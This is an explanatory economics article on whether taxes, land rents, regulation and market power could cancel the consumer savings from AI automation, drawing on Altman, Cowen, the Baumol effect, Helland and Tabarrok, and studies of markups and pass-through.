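# Whether taxes, rents, regulation and market power can cancel the savings from automation

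## Production costs, prices and the cost of living

Automation, the use of machines and software for work that people used to do, makes many goods and services cheaper to produce. But the prices households pay also include taxes, the seller's profit margin, rent for land and the cost of complying with rules. If one of these grows while production gets cheaper, buyers receive only part of the saving, and in principle they could receive none of it. Economists have long studied these parts of the price separately. The prospect of very cheap machine intelligence is a reason to study their combined effect.

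In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked readers to imagine everything, including housing, education, food and clothing, becoming half as expensive every two years. At that rate, a rent of $1,600 would fall to $50 after ten years. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which made computing cheaper for decades. Altman reasoned that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so prices will have to fall once AI supplies labour for almost nothing. However, his example of a nearly free house assumes that the buyer already owns the land on which robots build it.

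Altman repeated the forecast at a GovAI seminar, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), where he told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but called his economic ones "probably bad". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, replied that he did not read the essay literally. Gale thought Altman could claim victory even if productivity doubled only every four years and in only half of the economy. If prices in that half of the economy halved as productivity doubled, a household that spent half its money there would save a quarter of its budget over the first four years. This is a large saving, but far smaller than if all prices halved every two years.

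Since then Altman has added exceptions. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, he expected many goods to become far cheaper eventually, but thought the prices of land, other things in fixed supply and luxuries might rise even more. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* reports that in January 2026 he called AI "massively deflationary". According to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, he exempted areas where social or government policy prevents prices from falling, and gave house-building in San Francisco as his example. These exceptions narrow the forecast considerably, by an amount that depends on how much households spend on land, housing and the other exempted goods.

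In July 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked which of four big items in an American household's budget AI would make cheaper, mostly within the next five years. His post, *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress*, appeared on his blog Marginal Revolution.

He expected little relief on rent, because even very powerful AI does not ease the limits on housing supply. AI could raise rents in some places by making it more profitable to live near other talented people. It might also let people move to cheaper places, such as Maine, and pay less even if rents did not fall anywhere. He thought better crops, irrigation and weather forecasts could make food cheaper in twenty years, but improvements in farming spread slowly (much of rural Mexico still does without tractors), and in the short run AI's demand for energy could make food more expensive. In education, curious and motivated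 people already learn more for less money, but the early school years cost as much as ever and older students will keep paying for credentials. In health care he expected great discoveries but also higher spending, because people who live longer, to 97 for example, buy more treatment over their lives. He concluded that living costs might not fall all that much "and could even go up".

The health care argument is about total spending, and it holds even if no treatment's price rises. A household that pays more because its members live longer gets those extra years in return. Its cost of living, meaning what it would have to spend to live as well as before, may even have fallen. Cowen's arguments about rent and credentials are about prices, and they support his conclusion better.

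Cowen put the question to Altman that October on his podcast Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman bet that health care would get cheaper, because cures and cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic illness, and said he would be very disappointed if food prices were not down in a decade. He granted that housing "looks super hard", so the two men more or less agree about the largest item in the household budget. Their views on the other items were hunches, and neither offered a calculation.

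### What "cheaper" means

Production cost is the labour, machines, materials and energy needed to make one more unit of a good or service. The price is what the buyer pays, including tax. Statisticians track many prices at once with a price index. They choose a basket of goods, weight each good by its share of household spending in a starting year, and calculate what the same basket costs later.

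index = sum over all goods of (budget share × new price ÷ old price)

An index of 0.8 means the old basket now costs a fifth less. The cost of living, a looser idea, is what a household must spend to keep a given standard of living, compared with its income.

The comparison with income matters because central banks try not to let the general level of prices fall. The US Federal Reserve, like many others, aims for inflation of about 2 percent a year. If automation lowers the prices of so many goods that average inflation drops to zero, the central bank cuts interest rates. People and firms then borrow and spend more, and wages and other prices rise until inflation is back near 2 percent. Automation has still made people richer, but the gain appears as pay rising faster than prices. If prices rise 2 percent a year and incomes rise 5 percent, after ten years the same basket of goods costs 22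 percent more in dollars, but the share of a household's income needed to buy it has fallen by about a quarter.

Altman forecast that money would gain value, and Tangermann objected that this would reverse virtually every economic system in history. The objection is a fair warning about the overall price level, but it leaves open whether things will get cheaper relative to income, and it is not evidence against some prices falling relative to others. On relative prices, the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that US industries with unusually strong productivity growth had relative declines in producer price inflation (inflation in the prices producers charge).

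Average US household income before taxes rose 6.4 percent in 2025 while consumer prices rose 2.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). The average basket therefore became about 3.6 percent cheaper relative to income, even though prices rose. In 2024, income grew 2.4 percent and prices rose 2.9 percent (Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, in the bureau's annual report for that year), so the basket became slightly more expensive relative to income. One or two years of survey data cannot show the effect of automation, and the averages hide large differences between households. In 2024, income rose 6.8 percent for the poorest fifth of households and did not rise for the richest fifth.

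Some people can end up worse off even when goods get cheaper, because their wages may fall by more than prices. Altman told the GovAI seminar that AI would have enormous implications for the wages of cognitive labour. A bookkeeper whose pay drops by a third, for example, can buy about a sixth less even if prices fall by a fifth.

### The parts of a price

A formula separates the places where a saving can get stuck:

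price = (1 + tax rate) × markup × (production cost + land rent + compliance cost)

The tax here is a consumption tax, such as value-added tax (VAT) or sales tax. The markup is the price before tax divided by the cost of supplying one more unit, so a markup of 1.25 means the pre-tax price is 25% above that cost. Land rent is the payment for a location, excluding any building on it. Compliance cost is what the seller spends to satisfy rules, for instance on licences, inspections, paperwork and legally required staff. Land rent and compliance cost are both amounts per unit sold. Every amount is best read relative to income, for the reason above.

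Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and the seller also pays 10 in land rent and 10 in compliance costs. With a markup of 1.25 and a 10 percent tax, the price is 1.1 × 1.25 × 80, or 110. If automation halves the production cost to 30, the price falls to 1.1 × 1.25 × 50, or 68.75, a drop of 37.5 percent. The price falls by less than half because production made up only three quarters of the seller's costs, and the rent and compliance costs did not change.

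Any one of three changes would bring the price back to 110: a markup of 2.0, a tax of 76 percent, or a rise in combined rent and compliance costs from 20 to 50. The buyer pays the same in each case, but the money goes to different recipients.

| Case | Production | Rent and compliance | Seller's margin | Tax | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Production cost halves | 30 | 20 | 12.50 | 6.25 | 68.75 |
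| Then markup rises to 2.0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Then tax rises to 76% | 30 | 20 | 12.50 | 47.50 | 110 |
| Then rent and compliance rise to 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 110 |

Competitors can undercut a seller that charges twice its costs, so a markup of 2.0 lasts only if something keeps them out. A general sales tax of 76 percent is far higher than governments levy. The changes that would each cancel a halving of production cost on their own therefore look extreme, but smaller changes can cancel it together. A markup of 1.5, a tax of 20 percent and rent plus compliance of about 31 also give a price of 110, and a buyer might not find any one of them remarkable.

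Higher margins, land rents, taxes and compliance costs all keep part of a fall in production cost out of the price, but only some of them are waste. Where the money goes matters for judging whether anyone should object. Higher margins go to the firm's owners, and higher land rents go to landowners. Tax revenue goes to the government, which may return it to the same household as a school or a pension. Compliance uses up labour and materials, and in return the household gets whatever the rule achieves, which may be safer food or nothing.

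Each further halving of the production cost lowers the price by a smaller percentage. The second, from 30 to 15, cuts the price by 30 percent, from 68.75 to 48.13, and the third cuts it by 21 percent. If production became free, the price would still be 27.50, a quarter of the original, because rent and compliance costs would remain and the seller and the tax authority would still add their percentages. Making a single input cheaper also has a limited effect. *Three Observations* reports that the price of AI per token (the unit of text by which AI firms bill) fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. But if an input makes up a tenth of a product's cost, making it free lowers the price by a tenth at most, unless it also replaces other inputs. The case for large price falls therefore depends on AI replacing labour throughout production.

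The formula breaks a price into its parts but doesn't show how those parts affect each other. If a government raises a sales tax, for example, sellers may cut their margins to keep customers, so the price rises by less than the tax. The formula also assumes a constant percentage markup. If the seller in the example kept a fixed money margin of 20, instead of one equal to 25 percent of costs, the price after automation would be 77 instead of 68.75. The terms other than production cost can shrink too. AI may do much of the compliance paperwork, and Altman told Cowen he expects margins to go "dramatically down on most goods and services". If he is right, lower markups would add to the saving. The split between production cost and the other terms depends on a firm's place in the supply chain. A baker counts flour as a material, but the price of flour includes the miller's margin and the farmer's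 rent.

### From one price to a household budget

Altman and Cowen both expect the smallest savings on housing, so the natural test is how much its price would have to rise to cancel the savings on everything else. Suppose a household spends a third of its budget on housing and the price of everything else falls 30 percent. The household saves 20 percent of its old budget (two thirds of 30 percent). Because housing is only a third of that budget, its price must rise 60 percent to cancel the saving. In general, if housing's share of the budget is s and other prices fall by d, the price of housing must rise by d × (1 − s) ÷ s to cancel the saving.

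Housing costs would rise 60 percent relative to income over twenty years if they grew just 2.4 percent a year faster than income. The increase needed to cancel further savings would be smaller. Housing would by then take 53 percent of the budget, so if other prices fell by another 30 percent, a further rise of only 26 percent in housing costs would cancel the savings.

Housing's actual share of spending is close to a third. The latest US Consumer Expenditure Survey puts it at 33.9 percent of average household spending in 2025, or $27,790 out of $81,905, and Meyers and colleagues show that it stayed between 33.0 and 33.8 percent from 2021 to 2024. At 33.9 percent, housing costs would have to rise by 58 percent to cancel a 30 percent fall in the price of everything else. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts furniture, cleaning supplies, heating and electricity as housing, and automation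 could well make some of those cheaper. Shelter alone, meaning rent, the costs of owning a home and other lodging, came to $17,626, or 21.5 percent of spending. If everything except shelter became 30 percent cheaper, shelter costs would have to rise by 109 percent to cancel the savings. Measured spending also includes 12.4 percent for personal insurance and pensions, mostly Social Security deductions and retirement saving, which automation doesn't make cheaper. Leaving that out of the budget lowers the threshold for housing in the broad sense to about 47 percent. The figure of 60 percent is therefore a reasonable middle estimate within a wide range.

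The four items on Cowen's list, housing, food, health care and education, made up about 57 percent of household spending in the survey in 2025. Food was 13.0 percent, health care 7.9 and education 1.9. Transportation was 16.5 percent, more than food, so households would notice if driverless vehicles made travel much cheaper, but Cowen's post mentions them only as a way to avoid accidents. The shares for health care and education are small partly because the survey records only what households pay directly. It does not count employers' contributions to health insurance or the taxes that fund public schools under those headings, though households bear them through lower wages and smaller take-home pay.

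Poorer households spend a larger share of their money on housing. Meyers and colleagues report that housing spending in the lowest fifth by income rose by $620, or 4.4 percent, in 2024, which implies a total of about $14,700. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025) puts that group's total spending at $35,046, so housing took roughly 42 percent of it. The highest fifth spent about three times as much on housing, according to Traders Union's *U.S. household spending gap highlights pressure on lower-income consumers*, but its total spending was $150,342, so housing took a little under 30 percent. To cancel a 30 percent fall in the cost of everything else, housing costs would have to rise by 41 percent for the poorest fifth and by about 70 percent for the richest.

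The difference is larger than those shares suggest, because poor households mostly rent and rich ones mostly own. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rent's share of the budget is 10.9 percentage points higher for the lowest fifth than for the highest, while the share for owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their own homes, is 7.4 points lower. When the price of housing rises, tenants pay more rent, while an owner who stays in a paid-off house pays no more, apart from any rise in property tax, and holds a more valuable asset. Cheaper groceries would also help the poor proportionally more. The lowest fifth spent $3,843 on food at home in 2024, or 11 percent of its spending, compared with 7.9 percent for the average household, according to the series *Expenditures* (2025) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service.

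These calculations assume a fixed basket of goods, but people change what they buy. A household that moves to Maine when city rents rise lowers its housing costs, although an index of the old basket would show only the rent increase. New goods are a bigger omission. A cure that did not exist in the starting year has no weight in that year's basket, and neither does custom software, which households never bought when it took a team of programmers a year to write. Free services are missing for a similar reason. A speaker at an OpenAI event pointed out that Americans look at screens for about eight and a half hours a day and that much of what they consume there is free, so standard economic statistics miss a lot of its value.

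Most of these omissions make a fixed basket understate the benefits of technology, but at least one has the opposite effect. If employers start to require a degree for jobs that used to go to school leavers, a household has to buy something it could once do without, and the old basket omits the expense. Cowen's remark that people will still have to pay for credentials, however cheap learning becomes, describes a cost of this sort. The basket also excludes income tax and time spent waiting for an appointment, both of which can change how well a household lives even if shop prices stay the same.

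## Prices that rise without any policy: the Baumol effect

Automation can push some prices up even if no tax, rent, rule or margin changes. Suppose everyone earns the same hourly wage and labour is the only cost. A haircut always takes one hour of work, while the work needed to make a television falls from ten hours to one. At first a television costs as much as ten haircuts, and later as much as one, so the price of a haircut, measured in televisions, rises tenfold.

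The haircut's price in dollars can rise too. Suppose a household earns $20 an hour and works 20 hours to buy ten haircuts, at one hour's pay each, and one television, at ten hours' pay. The basket costs $400. Once a television takes an hour to make, the household can buy the same basket with 11 hours' work. If the central bank keeps the basket's price at $400, the hourly wage has to rise to about $36, and so does the price of a haircut. Barbers get the raise because they would otherwise leave for the television factory. A haircut still costs one hour's pay, and the household now has nine hours' pay left over.

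Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using string quartets. Helland and Tabarrok (2019) quantify his example in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* A Beethoven quartet took four musicians 40 minutes to play in 1826 and still did in 2010. At a production worker's average wage, adjusted for inflation, that labour cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, 23 times as much. Wages had also risen 23-fold, so the performance became "costlier but not less affordable".

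The household therefore keeps the whole saving on televisions, but the Baumol effect limits how much that saving is worth. Coey (2025) describes an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where people want equal amounts of each and only coding becomes more productive. Workers move into construction until almost everyone builds houses. Growth fades to zero, and people end up with at most twice as much of both goods as they started with. The limit is looser if people can substitute one good for another. Coey expects inventors to look for substitutes for slow-growing services, much as recordings replaced a lot of live music.

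### Prices in hours of pay

Since the haircut keeps costing one hour of pay, the Baumol effect alone cannot raise a price measured in hours of average pay. Rents, taxes and restrictions can. A second formula shows how:

price in hours of average pay = hours of work per unit × (pay in the trade ÷ average pay) × (price ÷ labour cost)

For the haircut in the example, none of the three terms changes. A rule that requires extra staff raises the hours of work. A licence that keeps newcomers out raises pay in the trade relative to other jobs. Higher land rent, taxes or margins raise the price relative to labour cost. But the terms can rise without any policy, for instance if patients want more nursing or if employers everywhere compete for educated workers. If a price rises when measured in hours of pay, something besides the Baumol effect is raising it, which may or may not be policy.

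The test also misses rules that block automation. If a rule keeps a haircutting machine out of barber shops, the price of a haircut stays at one hour of work when it could have fallen to ten minutes. The price in hours is flat, just as it would be if nobody had invented the machine.

In the United States, average hourly wages rose 131.1 percent between January 2000 and December 2025, while consumer prices rose 92.6 percent, according to Human Progress, a website that tracks living standards. The average basket therefore took 16.7 percent fewer hours of work to buy. The table shows the same calculation for individual items. Most of the price figures come from Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive* and run only to June 2025, so they slightly understate the change in hours. The haircut figure compares annual averages for 2000 and 2025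 from Official Data's *Haircuts priced at $20 in 2006*. The last column uses median weekly pay because high earners can pull up an average. Pew Research Center puts the median at $482 at the end of 1999 and $1,040 at the end of 2025.

| Item | Rise in dollar price | Change relative to average hourly pay | Change relative to median weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | 271% | +61% | +72% |
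| College tuition and fees | 194% | +27% | +36% |
| College textbooks | 181% | +22% | +30% |
| Childcare and nursery school | 152% | +9% | +17% |
| Medical care services | 144% | +6% | +13% |
| Housing | 108% | −10% | −4% |
| Food and beverages | 103% | −12% | −6% |
| Haircuts and similar services | 101% | −13% | −7% |

The price of a service that always took the same work at average pay would have risen 131 percent in dollars. Higher pay alone can therefore explain much of the rise in hospital prices and most of the rise in tuition, but both rose by clearly more than 131 percent. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026), which uses data to September 2025, shows childcare up 185 percent and medical care as a whole up 129 percent. On those figures, childcare costs 23 percent more hours of pay than in 2000, and medical care costs about the same.

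Housing passes the test despite its reputation, but the national index combines expensive cities with cheap ones and covers more than shelter.

Haircut prices have roughly followed the example. Television prices have fallen 98 percent since 1997, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*, partly because statisticians count a better picture as a price cut. Haircuts have become about a hundred times more expensive relative to televisions, but they take fewer hours of work to pay for, probably because barbers' pay has fallen behind that of other workers. Helland and Tabarrok find that barbers' real incomes have barely changed since 1960.

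Tuition can rise, measured in hours of work, even if education does not get more expensive to produce, because students may pay a larger share of the cost. Helland and Tabarrok report that the share students pay at public colleges rose from about 50 percent to nearly 75 percent between 2000 and 2015. That shift alone would raise students' bills by about half, which is more than the rise in the table, though the table also covers private colleges.

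### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, blames regulation for the rising prices. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, a March 2023 post on his newsletter pmarca, he presented a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors, some falling and others, including education, health care and housing, rising steeply. He foresaw a wall-sized television for $100 and a four-year degree for $1 million. He argued that the sectors with rising prices are heavily regulated, full of licences, price setting and cartels, and that regulation keeps out the technology that would have lowered prices, so that innovation there is "virtually forbidden". He expected regulation to keep AI out too, and concluded that AI cannot raise overall unemployment. The same premises imply that AI will not make college or hospitals cheaper.

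The chart is sound for what it shows, although housing looks worse in inflation-adjusted dollars than in hours of pay. Andreessen's causal claim is much weaker. Hospitals have bought a lot of new technology, including CT and MRI scanners, so "virtually forbidden" is an exaggeration. He also predicted that regulated sectors would grow towards 99 percent of the economy, but in Coey's model, which has no regulation, construction absorbs nearly all labour. Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen* that in a 2017 talk he had divided the economy into fast and slow sectors and described the slow ones as having almost no productivity growth, which fits the Baumol effect as well as it fits an explanation based on regulation.

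Whether automation makes teaching and medicine cheaper depends on why they became expensive. If it was because no machine could do the work, a machine that can do it should lower prices, but if it was because rules prevented the use of machines, better machines will not lower prices until the rules change.

### Helland and Tabarrok's evidence, and the replies

Helland and Tabarrok compared price growth in 139 American industries from 1987 to 2016 with three possible causes: productivity, regulation and market power. They measured productivity growth as the growth in output not explained by growth in labour, machines, energy and materials. They measured regulation with a database that estimates, from the text of federal rules, how heavily each industry is regulated. They measured market power by the share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms.

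Prices rose most in industries where productivity grew least, especially those that employ many college graduates. Growth in regulation had almost no relation to growth in prices. Market power had a weak relation to price growth, which disappeared when the tobacco industry and the petroleum and coal products industry were excluded.

Their case studies support the same conclusion. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of spending at public colleges from 1980 to 2014, so growing bureaucracy cannot explain the rising total. Malpractice payments are only about 0.12 percent of health spending. Americans also employ more teachers per pupil and more doctors per person than they used to. This fits the Baumol effect, which comes with higher incomes that let people buy more education and medicine, whereas rising waste alone should have led them to buy less. Subway construction is an exception.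 New York and Los Angeles pay 2 to 10 times as much for a subway line as cities in other rich countries, which the case studies attribute mainly to union contracts and a legal system that offers many ways to block a project.

Helland and Tabarrok report that doctors' real incomes tripled after 1960 while mean income rose by half, so doctors' pay doubled relative to the average. This fits the simple Baumol effect badly, because in the haircut example barbers' pay only keeps up with pay elsewhere. They attribute the extra increase to the rising price of skill throughout the economy, which is plausible, since nurses' incomes tripled as well. But medicine also limits entry through licences and training places, and the income data cannot separate a skill premium from an economic rent.

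In *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander found the book's case fairly convincing but doubted some of the wage data. Other sources put the rise in doctors' pay between almost nothing and 50 percent, and official tables showed teachers' salaries only 6 percent higher than in 1970, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. He also applied a version of the hours-of-pay test to private college and found that a year cost the average man five months' pay in 1971 and fourteen in 2016, a rise that the Baumol effect cannot produce.

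The economist Bryan Caplan argued that comparing growth in regulation with growth in prices may miss the effect of regulation, because an old rule can go on blocking cheaper methods without getting any stricter. He added that standard measures of regulation omit immigration limits, which restrict the supply of labour and so affect labour-intensive services most. The database also covers only federal rules, while states license most doctors and teachers.

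Andreessen's correlation between regulation and rising prices doesn't establish that regulation raises prices. Productivity tends to grow slowly in services that depend on a person's time and judgment, and these services also attract regulation because patients and parents find it hard to judge quality for themselves. Regulation and rising prices would then go together even if regulation had no effect on prices. Rising prices may also lead governments to intervene. Or regulation may slow productivity growth, in which case a statistical test would wrongly attribute regulation's effect on prices to productivity. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar services under different rules, or studying a rule that changed for reasons unrelated to prices.

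Tabarrok noted that the real price of new cars has halved since 1950, while the price of maintaining one has risen 75 percent. Car repair is neither heavily subsidised nor closed to newcomers, so a service can get more expensive without heavy regulation. But a post on the economics site Econlib reported that the price of plastic surgery rose 32 percent, less than consumer prices (47 percent) and far less than medical costs overall. Plastic surgeons' time is just as scarce as other surgeons', but their patients mostly pay for themselves.

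Caplan thinks government funding explains the difference. In *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, his first critique, he accepted the Baumol effect but argued that public spending greatly amplified it by raising demand for teachers and doctors. Helland and Tabarrok did not test this. Readers of his reply objected that health costs have grown more slowly in several countries where the government pays a larger share of them, and that the cost of veterinary care has also outpaced inflation without subsidies.

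Human Progress' *Time Pricing Mark Perry's Latest Chart of the Century* likewise notes that the five items whose prices rose in hours of pay are those with the most government intervention. This pattern cannot identify the cause, because there are only five items and four of them also rely on educated or hard-to-replace workers. The fifth item is textbooks. Productivity in printing has grown, so their price must have risen for some reason other than the Baumol effect.

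Tyler Cowen made a more general complaint in The Marginal Revolution Podcast's *The Baumol Effect* (2025), a debate with Tabarrok, that people use the effect to explain prices after the fact and that it cannot be used to make predictions. This is too harsh for a service whose productivity is known to be flat, since its price should then follow pay. But the effect cannot be used to identify which services' productivity will stay flat, and for AI that is the main thing to know. Helland and Tabarrok themselves expected online teaching and automated diagnosis to make education and medicine more productive.

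### Rules that require a person

Alex Danco (2025), who writes for Andreessen's firm, thinks the Baumol effect could appear inside a single job. *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury* starts with the ordinary version of the effect. If technicians can earn $150 an hour installing air conditioning in data centres, they will not repair a home unit for less. Danco then supposes that governments protect jobs by requiring a human to perform or approve some step of an automated service. If AI does 99 percent of a radiologist's work, the job still can't be finished without the remaining 1 percent, and the few people qualified to do it can charge a great deal. Their pay could keep rising until that last step is automated, and then collapse.

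Rising pay cancels more of the saving when the rule requires more human work. Suppose software turns an hour of reading scans into a six-minute human check. The radiologist's hourly pay would have to rise tenfold to bring the labour cost back to its original level, and a hundredfold if only 1 percent of the work remained. Such increases are hard to imagine unless cheaper scans multiply demand and the number of radiologists cannot grow. A rule that kept a person in the front seat of a driverless taxi for the whole trip would cancel far more of the saving, because the labour cost would not fall even if pay stayed the same.

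Danco's forecast of expensive dog walkers and repairmen also assumes that AI creates enough well-paid jobs to draw workers away from the old ones. If AI mostly displaces workers, former accountants and programmers will look for the work that remains, and pay for walking dogs may fall. The Baumol effect would then reverse, and human services would get cheaper. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), also from a16z, argues that productivity gains should make labour more valuable and so raise demand for it. Past automation mostly supports this, but past machines could not also do the new jobs that automation created.

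### Wages when AI can do nearly all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance and hospitality. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work explodes, so all of it is eventually automated. Some supplementary work may stay with people.

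Wages then have a ceiling. If the computing power needed to replace a barber costs $50 an hour, no barber can earn more than $50 an hour for long, however rich the customers become, because a machine would be cheaper. Where barbers still do the work, they earn less than that, so there is no reason to automate it. The Baumol effect depends on pay rising with productivity elsewhere, so in this economy it eventually stops. Before then, workers whose tasks computers cannot yet do may earn large temporary premiums, as Danco expects, and may lose them abruptly.

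Restrepo argues that labour's share of income falls towards zero, although total wages stay at or above their level before AI. Workers would not collectively accept less, he reasons, because they could always set up on their own and produce as they did before. He notes that this argument fails if they also need something scarce, such as land, for which they must compete with the AI economy. He expects the harm to be limited, since AI may expand the supply of land and energy, and wages and land rents together would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose, because they would not receive the rents.

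The hours-of-pay test would also be much less useful. A haircut would still cost about an hour's pay for a customer who lived on a wage similar to the barber's, but it would become steadily cheaper relative to income for anyone who owned a share of the computers. Prices in such an economy would have to be compared with a household's total income.

Restrepo's ceiling on wages holds only if customers are free to choose the machine. If a law requires a human, the price of that person's work could rise with buyers' incomes. Competition would still keep pay close to an ordinary wage if any displaced worker could do the job, but if only a small licensed group could, its members might take a growing share of what automation saved.

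## Market power and how much of a cost saving reaches the buyer

A licence can help sellers keep a saving, but companies without one can do it too. If customers have no close alternative, a firm can cut its costs and barely lower its price. Economists use the term "market power" for the ability to keep prices above cost. Pass-through, the share of a change in cost that appears in the price, measures how much of a saving reaches buyers.

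### One saving in three markets

Suppose automation lowers the cost of making one more unit of a product from 40 to 20. In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer the same product and all of them get the new machines. A seller that still charges 40 loses its customers to one that charges 39. Sellers keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 20, so buyers get the whole saving.

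This result holds only if every seller has the machines. A firm that has them to itself can charge 39, take the market and keep nearly all of the saving until its rivals catch up. *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2014) found a similar difference in nearly 40 years of data on American cement. Prices changed by the full amount of an industry-wide change in costs, however much competition there was. When only one firm's costs changed, it passed on only part of the change, and less of it where competition was stronger. Savings from AI that any company can rent should therefore reach buyers more fully than savings from software that one company keeps for itself.

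Now suppose a single firm sells the product and faces the demand curve p = 100 − q, where p is the price and q the number of units it can sell. If each unit costs c to make, then

profit = (p − c) × (100 − p)

Raising the price by 1 brings in about 1 more from each of the 100 − p buyers, but drives away one buyer, who was worth p − c. Profit is highest where the gain equals the loss:

p = (100 + c) ÷ 2

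When its unit cost falls from 40 to 20, the firm cuts its price from 70 to 60, passing on half the saving. It sells 40 units instead of 30, and its profit rises by 700, from 900 to 1,600. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 350, from 450 to 800. Even if the product cost nothing to make, the firm would charge 50.

A monopolist can also lower its price by more than it saves. Elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If elasticity has the same value e at every price, the most profitable price is c × e ÷ (e − 1), where c is the cost of making one more unit. With an elasticity of 3, the price is 1.5 times the cost, so it falls from 60 to 30 when the cost falls from 40 to 20. The price falls by 30 when the cost falls by 20 because the firm's markup also falls, from 20 to 10.

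| Market | Price at a cost of 40 | Price at a cost of 20 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| Monopolist, demand p = 100 − q | 70 | 60 | 50% |
| Monopolist, constant elasticity of 3 | 60 | 30 | 150% |

Both monopolists follow the same rule:

(price − production cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

The Lerner index is the share of the price that exceeds cost. It is 0 when price equals cost and approaches 1 as cost becomes a tiny part of the price. For a seller maximizing profit, it equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. On one straight-line demand curve, for example, elasticity is 2.3 at a price of 70 and 1.5 at a price of 60, so the index rises from 0.43 to 0.67 as the product gets cheaper to make. If buyers become less sensitive to price as the price falls, sellers pass on less than the full saving. Marto (2023) builds a model of the economy on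 this pattern, which goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall.

### Markups, profits and concentration

A firm with a high markup can still make a low profit, because it must also pay fixed costs, such as the cost of a factory or a computer program, which stay the same however much it sells. If the monopolist in the example had fixed costs of 1,500, its profit would be only 100 at a markup of 3.

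Automation often replaces hourly wages with an upfront payment for machines. When it does, the cost of making one more unit falls by more than society saves. Suppose a bakery spends $10 of labour on each cake, then replaces that labour with a machine that costs $8 per cake over its life. The bakery saves $2 a cake, but the cost of making one more cake falls by $10, so it needs a higher markup over that cost to pay for the machine. Part of the rise in markups that follows automation therefore covers the cost of the machines.

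Concentration measures how sales divide among firms. It is often calculated with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give an index of 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. Concentration alone doesn't show how high markups are, because two firms that sell identical goods may have to undercut each other down to cost, while a small brand with loyal customers can charge a high markup in a market with dozens of sellers.

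*Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews the best-known estimate of American markups, which De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger made from the accounts of listed companies. They found that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, enough to raise prices by a third if production costs had stayed the same. But the median markup was flat, and most of the increase came from high-markup firms gaining sales. Miller also quotes an estimate that profits stayed at 18 percent of GDP because higher fixed costs absorbed the higher markups. Concentration in American markets may even have fallen. *Scalable Demand and Markups* (Atalay, Frost and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 466 product markets between 1994 and 2019 in which concentration rose when the researchers defined markets broadly and fell when they defined them narrowly.

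Company accounts contain revenues and costs but no prices, so they cannot show whether a markup rose because the price went up or the cost went down. Helland and Tabarrok found a weak link between concentration and price growth, but markups may still have absorbed savings in industries where concentration did not change. Testing this requires prices and costs for particular products.

### Supermarket goods

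*Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) covers 133 categories of American packaged goods, such as cereal, shampoo and cold medicine, from 2006 to 2019. It estimates that production costs, adjusted for inflation, fell by an average of 2.1 percent a year and ended the period about 30 percent lower, while inflation-adjusted prices ended it 2 percent higher. The average Lerner index, which is the share of the price above marginal cost, rose from about 0.45 to 0.60, so prices went from roughly 1.8 times marginal cost to 2.5 times. On these figures, buyers received none of the saving because margins rose, although the goods may still have become cheaper relative to income.

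Döpper and colleagues did not observe costs directly, which is the weak point of their estimates. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to price, assumed that each firm charges its most profitable price given its rivals' prices, and calculated the cost at which the actual shop price would be the most profitable. If buyers appear less sensitive to price and the price hasn't changed, the estimated cost must fall. Some outside evidence supports the estimates. The inferred cost of coffee follows the world commodity price one for one, and Procter & Gamble, one of the largest firms in the data, expected a savings plan to cut its annual costs by $3.6 billion in 2019.

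Atalay and colleagues applied a simpler model of demand to 72 product markets and found that the median markup rose by about 10 percentage points from 2006 to 2018, with increases in 51 of the markets. The agreement between the two studies supports the demand model, but it is weaker support for the data and cost estimates, because both groups used Nielsen sales data and inferred costs from prices.

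Döpper and colleagues investigated why markups rose by starting from their model of 2006 and changing one factor at a time. Lower production costs alone raised the Lerner index by 13 percent, because sellers in the model pass on only part of a saving. Lower price sensitivity alone raised it by 15 percent, and the two together raised it by 29 percent, close to the actual increase. Concentration explained very little of the rise. A 200-point increase in the HHI of brand owners was associated with markups only 0.4 percent higher. Atalay and colleagues also found that changes in product ownership played a small role.

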